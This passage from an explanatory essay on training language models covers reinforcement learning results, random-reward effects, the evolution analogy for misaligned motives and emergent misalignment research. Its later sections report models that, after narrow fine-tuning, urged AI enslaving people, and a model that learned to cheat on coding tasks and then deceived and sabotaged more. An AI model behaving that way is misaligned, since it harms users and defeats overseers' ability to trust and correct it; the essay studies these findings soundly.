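and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight includes a right answer only about 0.8% of the time. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it can't favour a variant that mutation hasn't yet produced.

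Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on problems that a model solved rarely or never. In each of three rounds, they found such problems, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

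The result fits Yue and colleagues' view that new solutions have to come from outside the model. But 60 worked solutions can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, so the solutions may also have prompted the models to use methods they had already learned. Guessing may matter too, because two of the three tests came from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that made 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of them.

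Other results are more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above its earlier best-of-16 score, though a best-of-16 score is much easier to beat than a best-of-256 score. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a model trained for much longer than usual solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

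The two sides may partly be describing the same change. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem about 12% of the time. The practice would have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, which would let it solve a problem it almost never solved before.

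### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's maths even when the rewards were random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from 2025.

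Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so on average they should push each answer's probability up as often as down. One explanation of their effect is that a limit in the training method, called clipping, makes the pushes uneven. Suppose the limit stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to about 0.72, but the limit never stops it rising, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited in both directions. Random rewards would then make likely tokens even likelier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are. If the method a model uses most is a good one, the model's score could rise.

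Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the problems in MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* supports this, since only correct rewards reliably helped on the new arithmetic problems. If this explanation is right, what looked like a latent ability was mostly recall of memorised answers.

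Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems too, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, when its developers had switched to a smaller, more selective mixture of text. Each version wrote answers, which received random rewards, and both versions then trained on the same sets of answers and rewards. There were 16 runs of each kind.

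| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same material, so the difference must lie in the model. But the best runs overstate the typical gain. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers. Making random changes and then choosing the best of 16 runs amounts to a round of selection, even if no single reward contains any information.

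Choosing one run out of 16 supplies only four bits of information, far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been present and easy to bring out. Some of the improvement could come from better formatting. Mao and colleagues' prompts asked for the final answer on a separate line after a special mark. If a model could solve 70% of the problems but followed the format only 30% of the time, it would score 21% under a strict checker.

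Another of their experiments fits this possibility. They replaced the maths questions used in training with random tokens. When they kept the instructions, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instructions, no run got above 23%. Evidently the model could improve without seeing any actual problems, as long as it had a cue about the kind of task.

### Pretraining text contains the skills

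Written mathematics was absent from ancestral environments but is common in pretraining text. When a textbook works through a sum, the loss depends on how well the model predicts each step, so pretraining tests arithmetic directly. It tests proofs, program code and exam answers in the same way.

Wallace's problem barely arises for most of the skills that reinforcement learning brings out in a language model. These skills are latent only in the loose sense that the model rarely shows them without a prompt or further training. For example, in Mao and colleagues' results, random rewards began to produce large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, and the mid-training mixture included text chosen for particular tasks.

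Combinations of skills are better candidates for abilities that training never scored. With 1,000 basic skills, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four. One 500-token passage for each set would take about 21 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. A model that could handle any set of four would therefore have to handle many it had never seen. As with counting goats, the likely explanation is that training on some combinations could produce a general way of combining skills that also works on others.

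A strict test would use a skill that appears nowhere in the training text, such as playing a game invented after that text was collected. But the game's rules would probably still resemble those of known games, much as calculus relies on habits of thought that people already used for other things.

### The contraception argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply similar reasoning to motives in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but most people don't want as many descendants as possible. They want sex, good food, affection and many other things that used to go with having descendants. Once people had contraception, many chose to have sex without having children.

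Different motives can produce the same behaviour in every situation that the score covered, then lead to different behaviour in new situations. For example, an animal that seeks sweetness and one that seeks calories will choose the same ripe fruit, but they will respond differently to an artificially sweetened drink. Similarly, in the two-weight example, networks with different values of w₂ gave different outputs on the untested input. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that training an AI system to behave well doesn't ensure that it will want what its developers intended. They expect a very powerful system with other aims to be disastrous.

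In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. During training, reaching the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

Some critics say that selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose both the conditions and the traits they select for, as developers choose the training text and the rewards. People bred dogs to behave well around people, and on the whole dogs do, so it would be odd to judge them a failure because they don't try to maximise their number of puppies. Most of the dogs that behave badly come from breeds that people selected for aggression.

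These critics add that gradient descent is more precise than breeding because it adjusts every weight. Unlike a dog's genome, a language model can also represent a complicated idea such as human welfare. Further training might therefore attach a model's motives to the right idea.

A dog breeder selects for behaviour, and only in conditions the breeder can set up. Nobody has tested what dogs would do if they were cleverer than their owners and no longer depended on them. They might replace their owners with people who suited them better. Having a concept also doesn't mean caring about it, since a model that can describe human welfare can also write convincing dialogue for a villain. The comparison with breeding is most reassuring if developers keep testing and correcting a system as it becomes more capable, which depends on how they work and not on gradient descent.

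Pope made another criticism, that evolution shapes learning rules and only indirectly shapes minds. Children aren't born wanting ice cream, for example, but come to want it after they taste it and the brain's reward system responds. Training shapes the model itself directly, so the gap between human desires and reproductive success may be weak evidence about the gap between a model's aims and what it was trained to do.

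Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders can restate the argument in terms of lifetime learning. In this version, an engineer designed the human reward system 100,000 years ago to make people have children on the savannah. She gave them a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, both of which worked well there. Today she would find people drinking diet cola, exploring imaginary worlds on a screen and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. People's desires would have surprised her even though she chose the rewards herself. Unlike her, AI developers can watch the results and change the rewards, but only for behaviour they see.

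Even if weights are most like genes for questions about unused parts, learning within one lifetime seems at least as good a guide to motives as evolution. The contraception argument still applies under that comparison, but it is somewhat weaker, because most people end up caring about things their upbringing rewarded.

Critics also say there is little reason to trust the comparison with evolution if it is useful only for forecasting disaster. It doesn't help an engineer choose an optimiser, whereas ideas about the brain did inspire some successful network designs.

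Defenders of the analogy reply that evolution does suggest some general facts about training. Systems specialise in the conditions they were selected or trained under, lose abilities when those conditions change, and do best with moderate changes. Critics answer that people noticed most of these parallels after the fact. The critics are partly right, and some predictions that follow naturally from the analogy are wrong. For example, evolution would lead us to expect weights that have no effect on the output to drift, but in ordinary training they stay the same or shrink.

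The comparison with evolution is weak, but the argument depends on it less than it might seem. Scoring a system on its behaviour leaves its motives partly undetermined. This follows from how scoring works, and the coin experiment supports it without any reference to evolution. The prediction of disaster also assumes that the system will develop harmful aims as a result, that nobody will notice in time, and that the system will be powerful enough for this to matter. The example of contraception is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

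### Training one behaviour and changing others

If training a model on one behaviour doesn't determine its other behaviours, those might stay as they were or change too. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of the second kind, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity.

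After being trained on insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a security class. The code alone therefore didn't cause the change, which apparently depended on what the exchange implied about the assistant.

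Later work found the effect in other settings:

- Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect.
- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature, associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, that became more active in the misaligned models. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.
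- Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable in training, the wider misbehaviour fell sharply.

These experiments support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because training that scored one behaviour also changed others that nobody had scored. The results are also somewhat reassuring, because the changes were recognisable as ordinary human villainy rather than something alien, and they were easy to reverse in the models tested. Good behaviour may also spread from a narrow set of examples, as bad behaviour did here.

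A speculative proposal treats emergent misalignment as a case of correlated traits, much as selection for longer legs can also make animals heavier.

The best-known example from animal breeding is Dmitry Belyaev's Soviet experiment, which began in 1959. He bred silver foxes for tameness, and over the generations some developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. The foxes came from fur farms where some of these traits already existed, which weakens the example.

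In a network, the entries of the kernel would replace the covariances between traits. If the weights that make insecure code more likely also affect answers about ethics, a gradient step on the code will change those answers. Pretraining may have created this link because the link improved predictions. In a novel or an internet forum, someone who deliberately sabotages another person's work is more likely to say other malicious things, so a model predicts such text better if it represents malice as a single trait. On this account, emergent misalignment is a by-product of the ability to predict what malicious people say, which pretraining did test.

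That would explain why the security class made a difference, but so would simpler accounts in which the model learns to play a different character. Researchers could test the proposal by calculating the relevant kernel entries before fine-tuning and checking whether they predict which behaviours will change and by how much. The prediction might hold only for the first few steps, since the kernel can change during training.
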